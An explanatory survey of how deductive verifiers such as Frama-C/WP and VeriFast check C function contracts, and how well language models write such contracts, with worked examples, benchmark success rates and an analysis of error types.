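# Language models writing verification contracts for C programs: success rates, failures and missing dependency context

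## Contracts for C functions and how a verifier checks them

Deductive verification is a way to prove, without running a program, that its code meets a formal specification on every input the specification allows. In C, this is usually done one function at a time. Each function gets a contract, which formally states what the function requires when it is called, what it guarantees when it returns, and which memory it may modify. A deductive verifier turns the code and the contract into logical formulas. If it proves all of them, the code meets the contract.

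The verifier needs the contract because source code does not specify what a function is meant to do. A loop that lowers some elements of an array may be right or wrong, depending on what its author intended. The body of a function also does not show whether its callers will pass a valid pointer or a sensible length.

Writing contracts has long been slow work for experts. Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast*, cite an authorization engine at Amazon Web Services that took four expert person-years to verify. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *VERDICT*, call constructing contracts the central bottleneck of the method. Both groups study whether large language models can write the contracts instead. To interpret their success rates, a reader needs to know what the verifier checks.

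### The clauses of a contract

The basic notation is the Hoare triple, {P} f {Q}. It means that whenever the precondition P holds before f runs, the postcondition Q holds afterwards. The same notation works for a single statement. For example, {x + 1 > 0} x = x + 1; {x > 0} is a valid triple, because x is positive after the assignment exactly when x + 1 was positive before it.

For C programs the most common notation for contracts is ACSL, the ANSI/ISO C Specification Language, which programmers write inside comments that begin with `/*@`. The ordinary compiler ignores these comments. Baudin, Cuoq and colleagues (2026), in *ANSI/ISO C Specification Language*, define the clauses as follows:

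- `requires` holds the precondition, which the caller must establish before the call.
- `ensures` holds the postcondition. It can refer to the returned value as `\result` and to the value an expression had on entry as `\old(e)`.
- `assigns` is the frame condition, the list of memory locations that the function may modify. Any location outside the list has the same value after the call as before it.
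- `loop invariant` is a property that is true before the loop starts and that every iteration preserves.
- `loop assigns` is the frame condition of the loop: a location outside this list keeps the value it had when the loop began.
- `loop variant` is an integer expression that shrinks with every iteration and is not negative when an iteration begins. No integer can do that forever, so the loop must end.

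If a contract omits `requires` or `ensures`, the missing clause defaults to `\true`, which imposes no condition. If it omits `assigns`, the caller has no information about the function's side effects.

Lin and colleagues include termination in their definition of the triple. In ACSL, an `ensures` clause constrains the state when a function returns but does not guarantee that it returns, so a loop variant is needed to prove that the function's loops terminate.

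### A worked example

The function `clamp_all` takes an array `a` of `n` integers and lowers every element above `hi` to `hi`. Here it is with a contract and loop annotations. The words before the colons only name the properties.

```c
/*@ requires size: n >= 0;
    requires mem: \valid(a + (0 .. n-1));
    assigns a[0 .. n-1];
    ensures capped: \forall integer k; 0 <= k < n ==> a[k] <= hi;
*/
void clamp_all(int *a, int n, int hi)
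{
  /*@ loop invariant bounds: 0 <= i <= n;
      loop invariant done: \forall integer k; 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] <= hi;
      loop assigns i, a[0 .. n-1];
      loop variant n - i;
  */
  for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)
    if (a[i] > hi)
      a[i] = hi;
}
```

The caller must pass a non-negative length and a pointer to at least `n` accessible cells. If it does, the function modifies nothing outside those cells and leaves none of them above `hi`.

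WP, a plug-in for the open-source C analysis platform Frama-C, checks such contracts. Its name stands for weakest precondition. Given a property that must hold after a statement, WP computes the least demanding property that must hold before it. For an assignment, it does this by substitution, as in the triple for `x = x + 1` above. WP works backwards from the postcondition Q to the start of the function to get a formula W, then uses a prover to try to show that the precondition P implies W.

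WP cannot push a formula back through an unknown number of loop iterations, so it uses the loop invariant instead. It proves that the invariant holds on entry and that one arbitrary iteration preserves it. It then assumes that the invariant holds and the loop condition is false at the start of the code after the loop.

Each formula that WP must prove is a proof goal, which other authors call a proof obligation or verification condition. Baudin, Bobot and colleagues (2026), in *WP Plug-in Manual*, list how many goals each clause produces: one for an `ensures`, two for each loop invariant, two for an integer loop variant, and one for each written location under `assigns` and `loop assigns`. For `clamp_all` they are these:

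| Clause | Goal | Why it holds |
|---|---|---|
| `bounds`, on entry | 0 <= 0 <= n | `size` gives n >= 0 |
| `bounds`, preserved | 0 <= i+1 <= n | i < n inside the loop |
| `done`, on entry | every cell before index 0 is at most `hi` | there is no such cell |
| `done`, preserved | every cell up to and including index i is at most `hi` | the body changes only `a[i]`, and leaves it at most `hi` |
| `loop variant`, non-negative | n - i >= 0 when an iteration begins | i < n inside the loop |
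| `loop variant`, decreasing | n - (i+1) < n - i | arithmetic |
| `loop assigns` | the loop writes only `i` and cells of `a[0 .. n-1]` | 0 <= i < n at the write |
| `assigns` | the function modifies only `a[0 .. n-1]` | the loop makes the only writes to the array |
| `capped` | every cell before index n is at most `hi` | on exit i >= n, so `done` covers all of them |

The second row shows the simplest example of the calculation. To check that `i++` preserves `0 <= i <= n`, the verifier replaces `i` with `i+1`, and the result, `0 <= i+1 <= n`, follows from the invariant and the loop condition. The table also shows that annotations depend on each other. Only the entry goal for `bounds` uses `n >= 0`, so an annotator who wrote the weaker invariant `0 <= i` could drop `n >= 0` from the contract and still prove the rest.

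WP first tries to discharge (prove) every goal with its built-in simplifier, Qed. It passes the goals that remain to an SMT solver, an automatic prover for formulas about numbers, arrays and similar data. Alt-Ergo is the default solver, and Z3 and cvc5 are common alternatives.

A run on `a = {5, 9, 2}` with `n = 3` and `hi = 6` looks like this:

| Moment | `i` | `a` | Cells that `done` covers | `n - i` |
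|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 0 | {5, 9, 2} | none | 3 |
| After one iteration | 1 | {5, 9, 2} | `a[0]` | 2 |
| After two iterations | 2 | {5, 6, 2} | `a[0]`, `a[1]` | 1 |
| After three iterations | 3 | {5, 6, 2} | all three | 0 |

Both invariants hold in every row, and the variant decreases by one each time. A test would confirm this only for this array, but the goals are not specific to any array or length, so proving them covers every input that satisfies the precondition.

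The goals so far do not cover runtime errors, because WP assumes by default that the program has none. A runtime error is an operation that C leaves undefined or that crashes, such as an invalid memory access, a signed overflow or a division by zero. The option `-wp-rte` adds a check for each operation that could cause one. In `clamp_all`, these operations are the read of `a[i]`, the write to `a[i]` and the addition in `i++`. The contract includes the precondition `mem` for the two memory checks.

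A verifier can prove every goal without checking that a function accesses memory safely. In the WP manual, Baudin and colleagues verify a function that swaps two integers through pointers. Their initial contract has two `ensures` clauses and no precondition. WP proves 4 of 4 goals, although a caller could pass invalid pointers, and warns only that runtime guards are missing. With `\valid` preconditions, an `assigns` clause and the `-wp-rte` option, the same function yields 10 goals, which include memory safety checks, and WP proves them all.

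### What the verifier does at a call

Deductive verifiers are modular. When one function calls another, the verifier checks that the callee's precondition holds at the call, then assumes the callee's postcondition and frame condition without analyzing the callee's body.

Suppose `main` declares `int b[3] = {5, 9, 2};` and calls `clamp_all(b, 3, 6)`. WP generates one goal for each `requires` clause, that 3 is not negative and that `b` has three valid cells. After the call, it keeps its facts about all other memory but drops those about the contents of `b`, because the frame condition allows any change there. It then adds the hypothesis that `b[0]`, `b[1]` and `b[2]` are at most 6. WP can now prove in `main` that `b[1] <= 6`, but not that `b[0]` is still 5, because the contract doesn't guarantee it.

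The rule lets the method scale, since a caller's proof stays the same size however long its callees are. It also makes each function's proof depend on the quality of other functions' contracts. Lin and colleagues illustrate this with a function `reverse`, which reverses an array by calling `swap(a, i, n - 1 - i)` in a loop, and a `main` that calls `reverse` on {1, 2, 3}. If `reverse` has only the postcondition `\true`, the verifier cannot prove in `main` that the array has become {3, 2, 1}, even though the code is correct. If `swap` has a needless precondition `i >= j`, the verifier cannot prove that the calls in `reverse` satisfy it, because `i` is the smaller index in every iteration. If `reverse` requires only `n >= 0`, the verifier cannot show that the cells passed to `swap` are valid.

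The rule does not use the callee's body, so it also applies when the body is unavailable. The callee's contract is then an unproved assumption. Under the ACSL definition, a function declared without a body or an `assigns` clause may modify everything, and Baudin and colleagues conclude in the ACSL manual that a contract for such a function is mandatory in practice.

### What a proof establishes and what a failure means

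A complete proof establishes that the code meets the contract, provided the proof's assumptions hold. WP assumes axioms and clauses marked `admit` without generating goals to check them. Its default memory model keeps integers, floating-point numbers and pointers in separate arrays, so it cannot handle code that casts an `int` pointer to a `char` pointer to read individual bytes.

Proving that a function meets its contract does not show that the contract captures the intended behavior. In the Frama-C project's ACSL tutorial, the function `max_ptr` swaps two pointed-to values, if necessary, to put the smaller one first. The tutorial's opening contract requires two valid pointers and ensures `*p <= *q`, but a body that sets both values to zero would also satisfy it. According to the tutorial, partial specifications like this are likely to be the usual case in real projects, with informal descriptions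 covering the rest.

A contract can also be provable because no state satisfies its precondition, in which case every postcondition follows. WP's smoke tests check for this by trying to prove `\false` from the preconditions or the loop invariants. A proof shows that they are contradictory, but failure to find one doesn't show that they are consistent.

A failed proof is harder to interpret than a successful one. *AutoACSL* (Zhou, Luo and Xu, 2026) treats an unproved goal as a sign of either a potential bug or an incomplete specification, and in `clamp_all` both problems can leave the same goal unproved. If a programmer mistypes the loop condition as `i < n - 1`, the loop skips the last cell and the goal for `capped` stays unproved. If the code is correct but the annotator forgets the invariant `done`, WP has no facts about the array's contents after the loop, so it can't prove the goal for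 `capped` either.

A property may hold throughout a loop and still be too weak to prove as an invariant. In the ACSL manual, Baudin and colleagues give a loop that starts with x = 0 and y = 10, and that adds one to x and subtracts one from y while y is positive. The property `0 <= x < 11` is always true, but the proof fails because an iteration that began with x = 10 and y = 5 would violate the property, and nothing in the annotation rules out that state. Adding `x + y == 10` rules it out, and the proof succeeds. People and models that annotate loops have to find such strengthenings themselves.

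WP can fail to verify a function even when its code and annotations are adequate. By default, it gives a solver two seconds per goal, and the solver may need longer to prove a true formula or may be unable to prove it at all. ACSL's frame conditions allow a function to write to a location outside its `assigns` list if it restores the old value before returning, but WP rejects such a function because it checks that every write falls within the list. The workaround in the WP manual is to list the extra location and add a postcondition that its value is unchanged. WP can also request a counterexample from some solvers, which is a set of values meant to make the goal false. The values may not be enough to do so, so a counterexample is worth investigating but does not by itself prove a bug.

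### The main verifiers and their demands

Frama-C/WP users mostly write the clauses described above, and for ordinary array and arithmetic code the solver then searches for the proofs. Harder goals may also need intermediate assertions, lemmas or hints about which proof steps to try.

VeriFast, from KU Leuven, uses separation logic, a logic for pointer programs that tracks which memory each part of the program owns. This is a small VeriFast contract for a function that exchanges the `val` fields of two structures:

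```c
void swap_vals(struct node *x, struct node *y)
//@ requires x->val |-> ?vx &*& y->val |-> ?vy;
//@ ensures  x->val |-> vy &*& y->val |-> vx;
```

The assertion `x->val |-> ?vx` means that the function owns the field `x->val` and that `vx` names its current value. The connective `&*&` means that both parts hold for separate regions of memory, so `x` and `y` cannot be the same node. The contract needs no `assigns` clause to state the frame condition, because the function may touch only memory that it owns, and the precondition lists all of that memory.

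Data structures of unbounded size need more annotation. To describe a linked list, the annotator defines a recursive predicate that covers all its nodes. VeriFast does not reliably unfold such a predicate on its own, so the annotator writes `open` commands to expose a node's fields before the code reads them and `close` commands to fold them back into the predicate. Lemmas, functions that exist only as proofs, supply facts such as that two adjoining list segments form one longer segment. Fan and colleagues show a function that appends a node to a list. Its precondition is just `llist(head)` and its postcondition just `llist(result)`, but the proof takes 34 lines of annotation for 16 lines of code. The 60 verified programs in their dataset average 81 lines of specification and 43 lines of source code.

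That effort makes verification fast and predictable. Jacobs, Smans and Piessens explain on the project's page, *VeriFast*, that verification takes little time because neither the tool nor its solver has to search much for a proof. VeriFast steps through each function with symbols in place of concrete values. According to Vogels, Jacobs and Piessens (2015), it ends with either the message "0 errors found" or the source location of a potential error, and its guarantee holds unless the tool itself has bugs. WP gives a verdict on every goal, so an unfinished proof can be scored by how many goals were proved, while VeriFast shows only where verification stopped.

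The Verified Software Toolchain (VST) requires the most from its user. It works inside Rocq, the proof assistant formerly named Coq, in which a person builds a proof step by step and a small trusted program checks it. *Verif_sumarray*, a chapter of the online textbook *Software Foundations*, specifies a function that sums an array. The precondition bounds the array's size and values, and uses a separation-logic clause to require that the memory at the array's address contain a given mathematical list of integers. The postcondition requires that the function return the sum of that list and that the array still be in memory with the same contents.

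After writing this specification, the user must use semi-automatic proof commands to help prove that the function body satisfies it. A model that writes for VST therefore has to produce proofs as well as contracts. The proofs use the same formal definition of C as the verified compiler CompCert. According to Rocq's *package coq-vst* (2025), the project aims to ensure that properties proved of the source program also hold of the machine code that runs.

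Bounded model checkers such as CBMC need no loop invariants because they unroll each loop a fixed number of times and search for a violation within that bound. Their result covers every execution only if they can also show that none exceeds the bound, whereas the proof of `clamp_all` holds for arrays of every length.

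## Success rates for a single attempt and how they are counted

The simplest way to get a contract from a language model is to show it the code, ask for annotations and run the verifier once on the answer, without giving the model error messages or a second try. Published success rates for single attempts range from below 10% to about 95%. Some of this spread comes from differences in the models and programs, but much of it comes from how researchers define success.

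### What counts as a success

The easiest test is whether the annotations parse, which means Frama-C accepts them as well-formed ACSL with consistent types. Annotations must pass this test before WP can prove anything about them, but they can still be false.

The discharge rate is the share of proof goals that the verifier proves. The full-proof rate is the share of functions or programs for which it proves every goal. Suppose a model annotates ten functions, WP generates ten goals for each, and one goal in every function stays unproved. The discharge rate is then 90% and the full-proof rate is 0%. The table compares this example with two other invented results.

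| Invented result for ten functions | Discharge rate | Full-proof rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ten goals each, one unproved goal in every function | 90% | 0% |
| Ten goals each, all ten unproved goals in the same function | 90% | 90% |
| Five functions with every goal proved, five with annotations that do not parse | 100% | 50% of all functions, or 100% of those that parse |

Annotations that do not parse produce no goals, so a discharge rate leaves them out unless researchers count them as zero. A full-proof rate also depends on whether the denominator is all programs or only those whose annotations parse, and Zhou and colleagues describe their denominator both ways. Discharge rates can also be calculated over all goals together or averaged across files. If WP proves one of two goals in one file and all 98 in another, it has proved 99% of the goals, but the mean of the two files' rates is 75%.

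A high discharge rate can hide the most important failure. *From Natural Language to Verified C* (Wang and Sun, 2026) shows annotations for a function that returns the first index at which an array holds a given value. WP proves 21 of the 22 goals, but it cannot prove that the returned index is the first one, which is the purpose of the function, because the annotations lack an invariant stating that no earlier cell holds the value.

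The model also affects how many goals there are. The annotations of `clamp_all` in the worked example give nine goals, and all of them hold. Without the invariant `done`, seven goals remain and the one for `capped` fails, so the discharge rate is 86%. If the model also deletes `capped`, WP proves all six remaining goals, and the rate rises to 100% because the contract no longer constrains the array's values.

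To prevent this, some researchers fix a target in advance, usually an assertion that the verifier must prove using the model's annotations. For `clamp_all`, the target could be `b[1] <= 6` in `main` after the call, which the verifier could not prove from an empty contract. Other researchers score only one kind of clause. For example, *AutoFraming* (2026) counts a function as a success if its frame conditions pass three checks, regardless of its postconditions.

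A contract can meet its target without being faithful, that is, without capturing what the function should do. For example, a function that writes `hi` into every cell would also satisfy the contract of `clamp_all`. To judge faithfulness, researchers have to compare the contract with written requirements, test cases or an expert's reading.

Wang and Sun report several of these measures for the same outputs. They gave GPT-5.4 an English description and asked for the C code and its ACSL annotations in a single answer. This is harder than annotating existing code, but the results show how quickly the number of successes falls from one measure to the next.

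| Task set | Tasks | Not rejected before proof | Every goal proved | Also judged to match the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval-X | 164 | 22 | 13 | 9 |
| FM-Bench | 70 | 37 | 31 | 31 |
| LiveCodeBench Lite | 201 | 69 | 21 | 13 |

On LiveCodeBench Lite, GPT-5.4's success rate is 34%, 10% or 6%, depending on how success is counted. Even the 6% figure is based on a lenient criterion, because Wang and Sun accept a contract that covers at least one branch of the required behavior. On HumanEval-X, most failures happened before WP began any proof.

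### The CASP dataset

Measuring these rates requires C functions that a verifier can handle. In *CASP*, Hertzberg, Sevenhuijsen and colleagues (2025) built the largest open collection of C functions with ACSL contracts at the time. They searched 25.7 million C files from The Stack, a public archive of open-source code, and found usable ACSL in 2,958. Of those, 1,180 needed only the standard C libraries. Frama-C verified 292 of these files unchanged, including the checks for runtime errors, and another 177 after Gemini 2.0 Flash repaired them. Hertzberg and colleagues extracted 506 function-contract pairs from the 469 verified files and inspected every pair by hand.

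This procedure favors easy cases. The functions do not depend on other functions in their files, most are short, and each has at least one contract that WP can prove. A success rate on CASP therefore measures performance only on isolated functions with provable contracts, not on code with callees or missing dependencies.

### One attempt by three models on CASP

*Evaluating LLM-Generated ACSL Annotations for Formal Verification* (Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan, 2026) compares three models with two conventional tools on CASP's source files. Beg and colleagues discarded 151 of the 506 files as empty or incomplete, leaving 355. Hertzberg and colleagues had verified CASP's files, so these defects probably arose during preprocessing.

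DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.2 and the open model OLMo 3.1 32B each annotated the files once, from the same prompt template. Beg and colleagues then ran WP with four solvers in turn and calculated the discharge rate of each file. Averaged over the solvers, the mean rates were 94% for DeepSeek, 82% for GPT-5.2 and 83% for OLMo, and the median was 100% for all three. The choice of solver changed a model's mean by little more than one percentage point.

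These means leave out most of the files. With Alt-Ergo, the solver that covered the most files, WP produced a result for only 134 to 177 of the 355, depending on the model. Beg and colleagues do not explain what happened to the rest. The next table uses Alt-Ergo's results to show how much the missing files matter. Its last two columns are calculated from the published figures. If the median file has a discharge rate of 100%, WP proved every goal in at least half of the files with a result. This gives a lower limit on the full-proof rate. The upper limit assumes that WP proved every goal in all the files with a result.

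| Model | Files with a result, of 355 | Mean discharge rate for those files | Mean if the other files count as 0% | Full-proof rate over all 355 files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 149 | 95% | 40% | 21% to 42% |
| GPT-5.2 | 177 | 81% | 40% | 25% to 50% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 134 | 83% | 31% | 19% to 38% |

DeepSeek's lead of 14 points over GPT-5.2 disappears once the missing files count as failures, because GPT-5.2 produced usable output for more files.

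Counting every missing file against the models is probably too harsh. Even the conventional tool with the most results produced them for only 207 of the 355 files, so Frama-C may have been unable to process many of the other 148 regardless of the annotations. Frama-C's value analysis plug-in, Eva, also failed on 210 of the 355 files before anyone had added annotations. With 207 files as the denominator, the mean discharge rates are 68% for DeepSeek, 69% for GPT-5.2 and 54% for OLMo. The most likely reason for the remaining gaps is annotations that do not parse, which are common in other single-attempt experiments.

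Beg and colleagues conclude that the two conventional tools are more reliable than the models. One is a Python script that inserts annotations wherever the code matches certain patterns. For example, it turns an `if` with two `return` statements into two postconditions and adds index bounds to loops. The other is Frama-C's RTE plug-in, which inserts only checks for runtime errors.

One of these tools averaged 99% and the other 72%, but the paper is inconsistent about which. Its summary table gives the script 207 Alt-Ergo runs and the 72% average, and the plug-in 115 runs and the 99% average. The detailed tables give the script 115 runs and the plug-in 207, so the labels seem to have been swapped. A lower score for the plug-in would make sense, because it adds pointer checks without the preconditions that WP needs to prove them. Whichever labels are right, one conventional tool scored below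 all three models, so the conclusion can hold for only one of the two tools.

The rates would not be comparable even with correct labels. The models wrote postconditions and loop invariants as well as safety conditions, so WP had stronger statements to prove. A tool that writes only a few simple annotations can score 99% without establishing what any function computes. Beg and colleagues found that some of the models' annotations were trivially true, so the models' scores have a similar weakness.

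### Full-proof rates on contest programs

In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (October 2026), Wang, Chen and colleagues report parse rates and full-proof rates over a fixed denominator. They took correct solutions, averaging 32 lines, to 500 programming-contest problems and rewrote the solutions' input and output as function parameters and return values. Each model received only the code and answered in one pass. A program counted as verified if Alt-Ergo and Z3 proved every goal within a 30-second limit.

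| Model | Annotations parse | Every goal proved | Every goal proved, among those that parse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 36.6% | 46% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 50% | 16.8% | 34% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 49% | 14.8% | 30% |

GPT-5.5's advantage over the other two models is largest in the parse rate. For every model, WP fails to prove at least one goal for more than half of the annotations that parse.

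Loops lower the rates sharply. WP verified GPT-5.5's annotations for 75% of the programs without loops and 26% of those with them. For programs with nested loops, GPT-5.5's rate was 14%, and the two weaker models together succeeded in 3 of 344 attempts. Since 79% of the programs contain a loop, a benchmark with fewer loops could double GPT-5.5's overall rate.

Wang and colleagues also gave the models the problem statement, which lowered the full-proof rate. GPT-5.5 fell from 36.6% to 25.2% with the statement and the code, and to 10.4% with the statement and only the function's signature. For example, one problem is to count the cells in a diamond-shaped figure, which the statement defines recursively, each figure being the previous one plus all adjacent cells. The code returns `2*n*(n-1)+1`. When GPT-5.5 was given only the code, it copied this formula into the postcondition, and WP proved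 it immediately. When it was also given the statement, it wrote a recursive definition of the count and a lemma equating that definition with the formula. Proving the lemma takes induction, which WP and its solvers could not do automatically.

The contract with the copied formula scores better, but it only repeats the code. If the formula in the code had been wrong, copying it would have produced a wrong contract that WP could prove. The recursive contract is closer to the requirement but counts as a failure. A full-proof rate is therefore higher for contracts that stay close to the implementation, which is dangerous if the code is wrong.

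Success rates in other studies also vary with the kind of code. *ConVer* (2026), which allows repeated attempts, reports success on 82% to 96% of programs in two collections of mostly algorithmic code. On the Frama-C benchmark, most successes came in the first iteration. On six programs from a parser for X.509 security certificates, which use pointers heavily, it reports success on two or three (33% to 50%).

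### Variation between runs

A model can give different answers to the same prompt. Beg and colleagues used the default temperature of 1.0, at which the model samples its words with some randomness, and took one answer per file. Wang and Sun set the temperature to 0, which removes most but not all of this randomness. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) points out that parallel computation on the hardware can still change the output, and that GPT-5 does not let users set the temperature at all.

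*Beyond Basic Specifications?* (2026) shows how the way attempts are counted can change a result on C. Its 49 programs include code that calls the function under study, so the contract must be fairly complete. Each model had five independent runs per program, and each run included rounds in which the system deleted annotations that had failed. With ordinary ACSL clauses, GPT-5 succeeded in at least one run on 32 programs and in at least two runs on 28.

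GPT-5's 65% success rate counts a program as solved if any of five runs succeeded, so it overstates the chance that a single run will succeed. Four programs succeeded exactly once, and the other 28 succeeded two to five times each. That gives between 60 and 144 successes in 245 runs, or a single-run rate of 24% to 59%. *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (2026) avoids this ambiguity by averaging over all 2,300 attempts on its 460 C programs and separating first-attempt successes from those that needed feedback.

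A model's overall success rate can stay steady across runs while its individual answers change. When GPT-5 wrote test cases for formal specifications in three runs, its success rate was close to 96% each time, but the number of valid tests stayed the same for only 33 of 43 requirements. A stable average is useful for comparing models, but it does not guarantee that a developer will get the same result twice for a particular function.

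Success rates on small benchmarks are also less precise. With 49 programs, one program changes the rate by about two percentage points. If the 500 contest programs were a random sample, GPT-5.5's 36.6% would have a 95% margin of error of about four points, so its lead over the other two models would be far too large to be due to chance.

### Whether the models had seen the answers

A benchmark is contaminated if its contents were in a model's training data. The model may then recall an answer instead of working it out. CASP was released in June 2025, but its source files were already public in The Stack, a dataset built for training code models. Hertzberg and colleagues call CASP uncontaminated for models trained before its release, which is true of the packaged dataset but not of the code inside it. Of the 469 verified files, 292 needed no repair, so a model's training data could have included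 many of the functions together with the contracts that Beg and colleagues asked for.

How much this raised the scores is unknown. ACSL is rare in public code, and the search for CASP found it in only about one file in 8,700. Hertzberg and colleagues suggest that this scarcity is one reason models struggle with the language. A model may have seen a contract once and still be unable to reproduce it.

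The risk with the contest programs is that a model may already know what they should compute, because the problems and solutions are public. But the solutions came without ACSL annotations, and Wang and colleagues changed their structure during rewriting, so a model is much less likely to recall a finished contract than with CASP.

Zhou and colleagues argue that memorization does not explain AutoACSL's results, because the same models did worse when given only the code. This comparison shows that the added program analysis helps, but not how much the models had memorized, because they were given the same programs in both conditions. A better test would use functions that have never been public, and Hertzberg and colleagues suggest reserving part of CASP for this purpose.

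### How old the tested models are

These experiments used older models than those available to developers in December 2026. GPT-5.2, which Beg and colleagues tested, came out a year earlier. *AutoFraming* appeared in October 2026 but used GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The most recent models in the C experiments above are GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-v4-pro. In November 2026, the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon as the three strongest models, so even the newest GPT model tested is a generation behind.

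Wang and colleagues also limited the models' performance by switching off thinking mode, in which a model reasons at length before answering. They did this to keep the answers concise. GPT-5.5 therefore scored 36.6% without one of its main strengths.

Newer models would probably do better. On the 49 programs in *Beyond Basic Specifications?*, the number verified at least once rose from 21 for GPT-3.5-Turbo to 28 for GPT-4o, 32 for GPT-5 and 42 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All four were run with the same basic clauses and the same method of deleting failed annotations. These runs included repair, so they indicate a trend but don't give a single-attempt rate.

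Work outside C gives some idea of what more recent models can and cannot yet do. In *Vero* (2026), AI agents build formally verified software repositories over many steps. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, satisfied all 191 specifications in an arithmetic library but none of the 82 in a project that constructs the real numbers. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), which concerns changes to real repositories, an audit accepted between 31.0% and 49.2% of the specifications that Anthropic's Opus 4.8 wrote.

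Low scores on such tasks need scrutiny too. In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models to write Rocq specifications for 164 small programming problems. A specification passed if a model could prove in Rocq that it accepted all the correct examples, and could not prove that it accepted any of the wrong ones. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, passed on 46 problems, or 28%. But when Yang and colleagues applied the first half of this test to specifications written by experts, the best model at proving succeeded on only 50 of the 164. Much of the apparent failure to write specifications therefore came from models' difficulty in proving things about them.

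## Why generated specifications fail to verify

Fan and colleagues repaired 354 failed VeriFast drafts by hand and recorded every error to find out whether the drafts were nearly right or badly wrong, which a success rate does not show. Some of these errors are specific to separation logic, and others can occur with any deductive verifier.

### The VeriFast experiment

The dataset has 303 functions from 60 C programs. Fifty of the programs come from VeriFast's public repository. Fan and colleagues wrote the other ten, which contain 45 functions, so that no model could have seen them in training.

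The models received each function in three forms. *Evaluating the Ability of GPT-4o to Generate Verifiable Specifications in VeriFast* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2024), a smaller study, first used this design. The function below, modeled on an example from that study, shows how the forms differ.

```c
struct tally { int count; };
//@ predicate has_count(struct tally *t, int n) = t->count |-> n;

void add_one(struct tally *t)
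//@ requires has_count(t, ?n) &*& n < INT_MAX;
//@ ensures  has_count(t, n + 1);
{
  //@ open has_count(t, n);
  int old = t->count;
  t->count = old + 1;
  //@ close has_count(t, n + 1);
}
```

The predicate `has_count(t, n)` means that the function owns the field `t->count` and that its value is `n`. The three inputs for this function would be:

- Natural language: the C code and a comment saying that the function adds one to the count.
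- Formal behavior: the C code, the predicate and the contract, but without `n < INT_MAX`.
- Formal behavior plus proof-relevant facts: the same, with `n < INT_MAX`, which rules out an overflow. For other functions, the added facts include which memory came from `malloc`, because VeriFast checks for leaks.

In all three cases the model had to supply whatever else the proof needed, which here includes the `open` and `close` commands.

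Fan and colleagues chose the prompt and the models in two pilot studies on their 45 new functions. They first compared eight prompts using GPT-4o. The best prompt presented one function at a time, along with passages from the VeriFast tutorial and example programs that shared words with that function. GPT-4o verified 64% of the functions with this prompt and at most 56% with any other. They then tried ten models and kept Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, the three that verified more than 60%.

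In the full study, each model made one attempt at each form of each function and received no feedback from the verifier. VeriFast accepted 855 of the 2,727 outputs, or 31.4%.

| Input | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language | 26.1% | 36.0% | 11.9% | 24.6% |
| Formal behavior | 24.1% | 38.9% | 25.4% | 29.5% |
| Formal behavior plus proof-relevant facts | 39.3% | 44.2% | 36.3% | 39.9% |

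Formal input helped GPT-4o most, tripling its success rate. Even with the fullest input, which included a contract known to be provable, every model left more than half of the functions unverified. Most of the difficulty therefore lay in the annotations inside the function.

The pilot rates were much higher than the 39.9% that the same models averaged on the same kind of input in the full study. The models did better on programs they could not have seen, which suggests that memorization did little to raise the overall rate. The comparison is rough because the new programs are also easier, averaging 32 lines of specification, compared with 91 for the repository programs.

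The kind of code mattered more than the input. Each function appears in only one row of the next table, so a concurrent function with a loop appears only under concurrent functions.

| Kind of function | Functions | Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary code that uses heap memory | 85 | 51.2% |
| Needs recursive predicates, such as those for linked lists | 134 | 30.9% |
| Concurrent | 45 | 12.3% |
| Contains a loop | 39 | 11.4% |

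The models also differed most on the harder code. Gemini 2.5 Pro verified 21.4% of the functions with loops, and GPT-4o verified 3.4%.

In the earlier GPT-4o study, VeriFast accepted 9 of 126 outputs (7%). This rate is not comparable with 31.4%, because each output was a whole file and a single error counted as a failure. More detailed instructions did not reduce the number of errors. A prompt that explained step by step how to write a specification led to 555 errors, compared with 539 for a prompt of a few sentences.

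### Compile, practical and theoretical errors

Fan and colleagues sampled 50 functions with low success rates and examined every failed output for each. Two authors independently repaired each output until VeriFast accepted it. Where their repairs differed, they kept the one with fewer changes. They found 1,652 errors, nearly five per failed output, and sorted them by severity.

| Severity | Errors | Example | Repair |
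|---|---|---|---|
| Compile: the annotations do not parse or have type errors | 383 (23%) | The contract of `dequeue` stands above the function's signature | Move it below the signature |
| Practical: the annotations are logically adequate, but VeriFast needs more help | 1,167 (71%) | `heap_merge` returns without opening the predicates for two empty heaps | Add two `open` commands |
| Theoretical: the annotations are logically wrong or too weak | 102 (6%) | The invariant of a loop that fills an array with zeros does not mention the zeros | State that the elements written so far are zero |

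The compile error in the table may come from confusing ACSL with VeriFast notation, since ACSL contracts go above the function and VeriFast contracts go between the signature and the body. In the earlier study, GPT-4o misplaced specifications 126 times when it started from natural language. It made 72 of these errors with the longer prompt, which told it where specifications go.

The practical error concerns a function that merges two heaps, which are trees that keep their smallest value at the top. The predicate `heap(h, m)` means that `h` is a heap with minimum `m`, with `m` defined as `INT_MAX` if the heap is empty. When both inputs are empty, the function returns the second one. The postcondition requires the minimum of the result to be the smaller of the two original minima, which is true here because both equal `INT_MAX`. But VeriFast cannot confirm this, because it does not use the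 equations inside a predicate until an `open` command exposes them.

Missing `open` and `close` commands more often cause memory access failures. If a model leaves out the `open` in `add_one`, VeriFast has the predicate `has_count(t, n)` but not the field inside it, so it stops at the line that reads `t->count`. If the model leaves out the `close`, VeriFast has the field at the end of the function but not the predicate that the postcondition requires. In 858 cases, or 52% of all errors, VeriFast lacked a predicate or a piece of memory it needed at some point in the proof.

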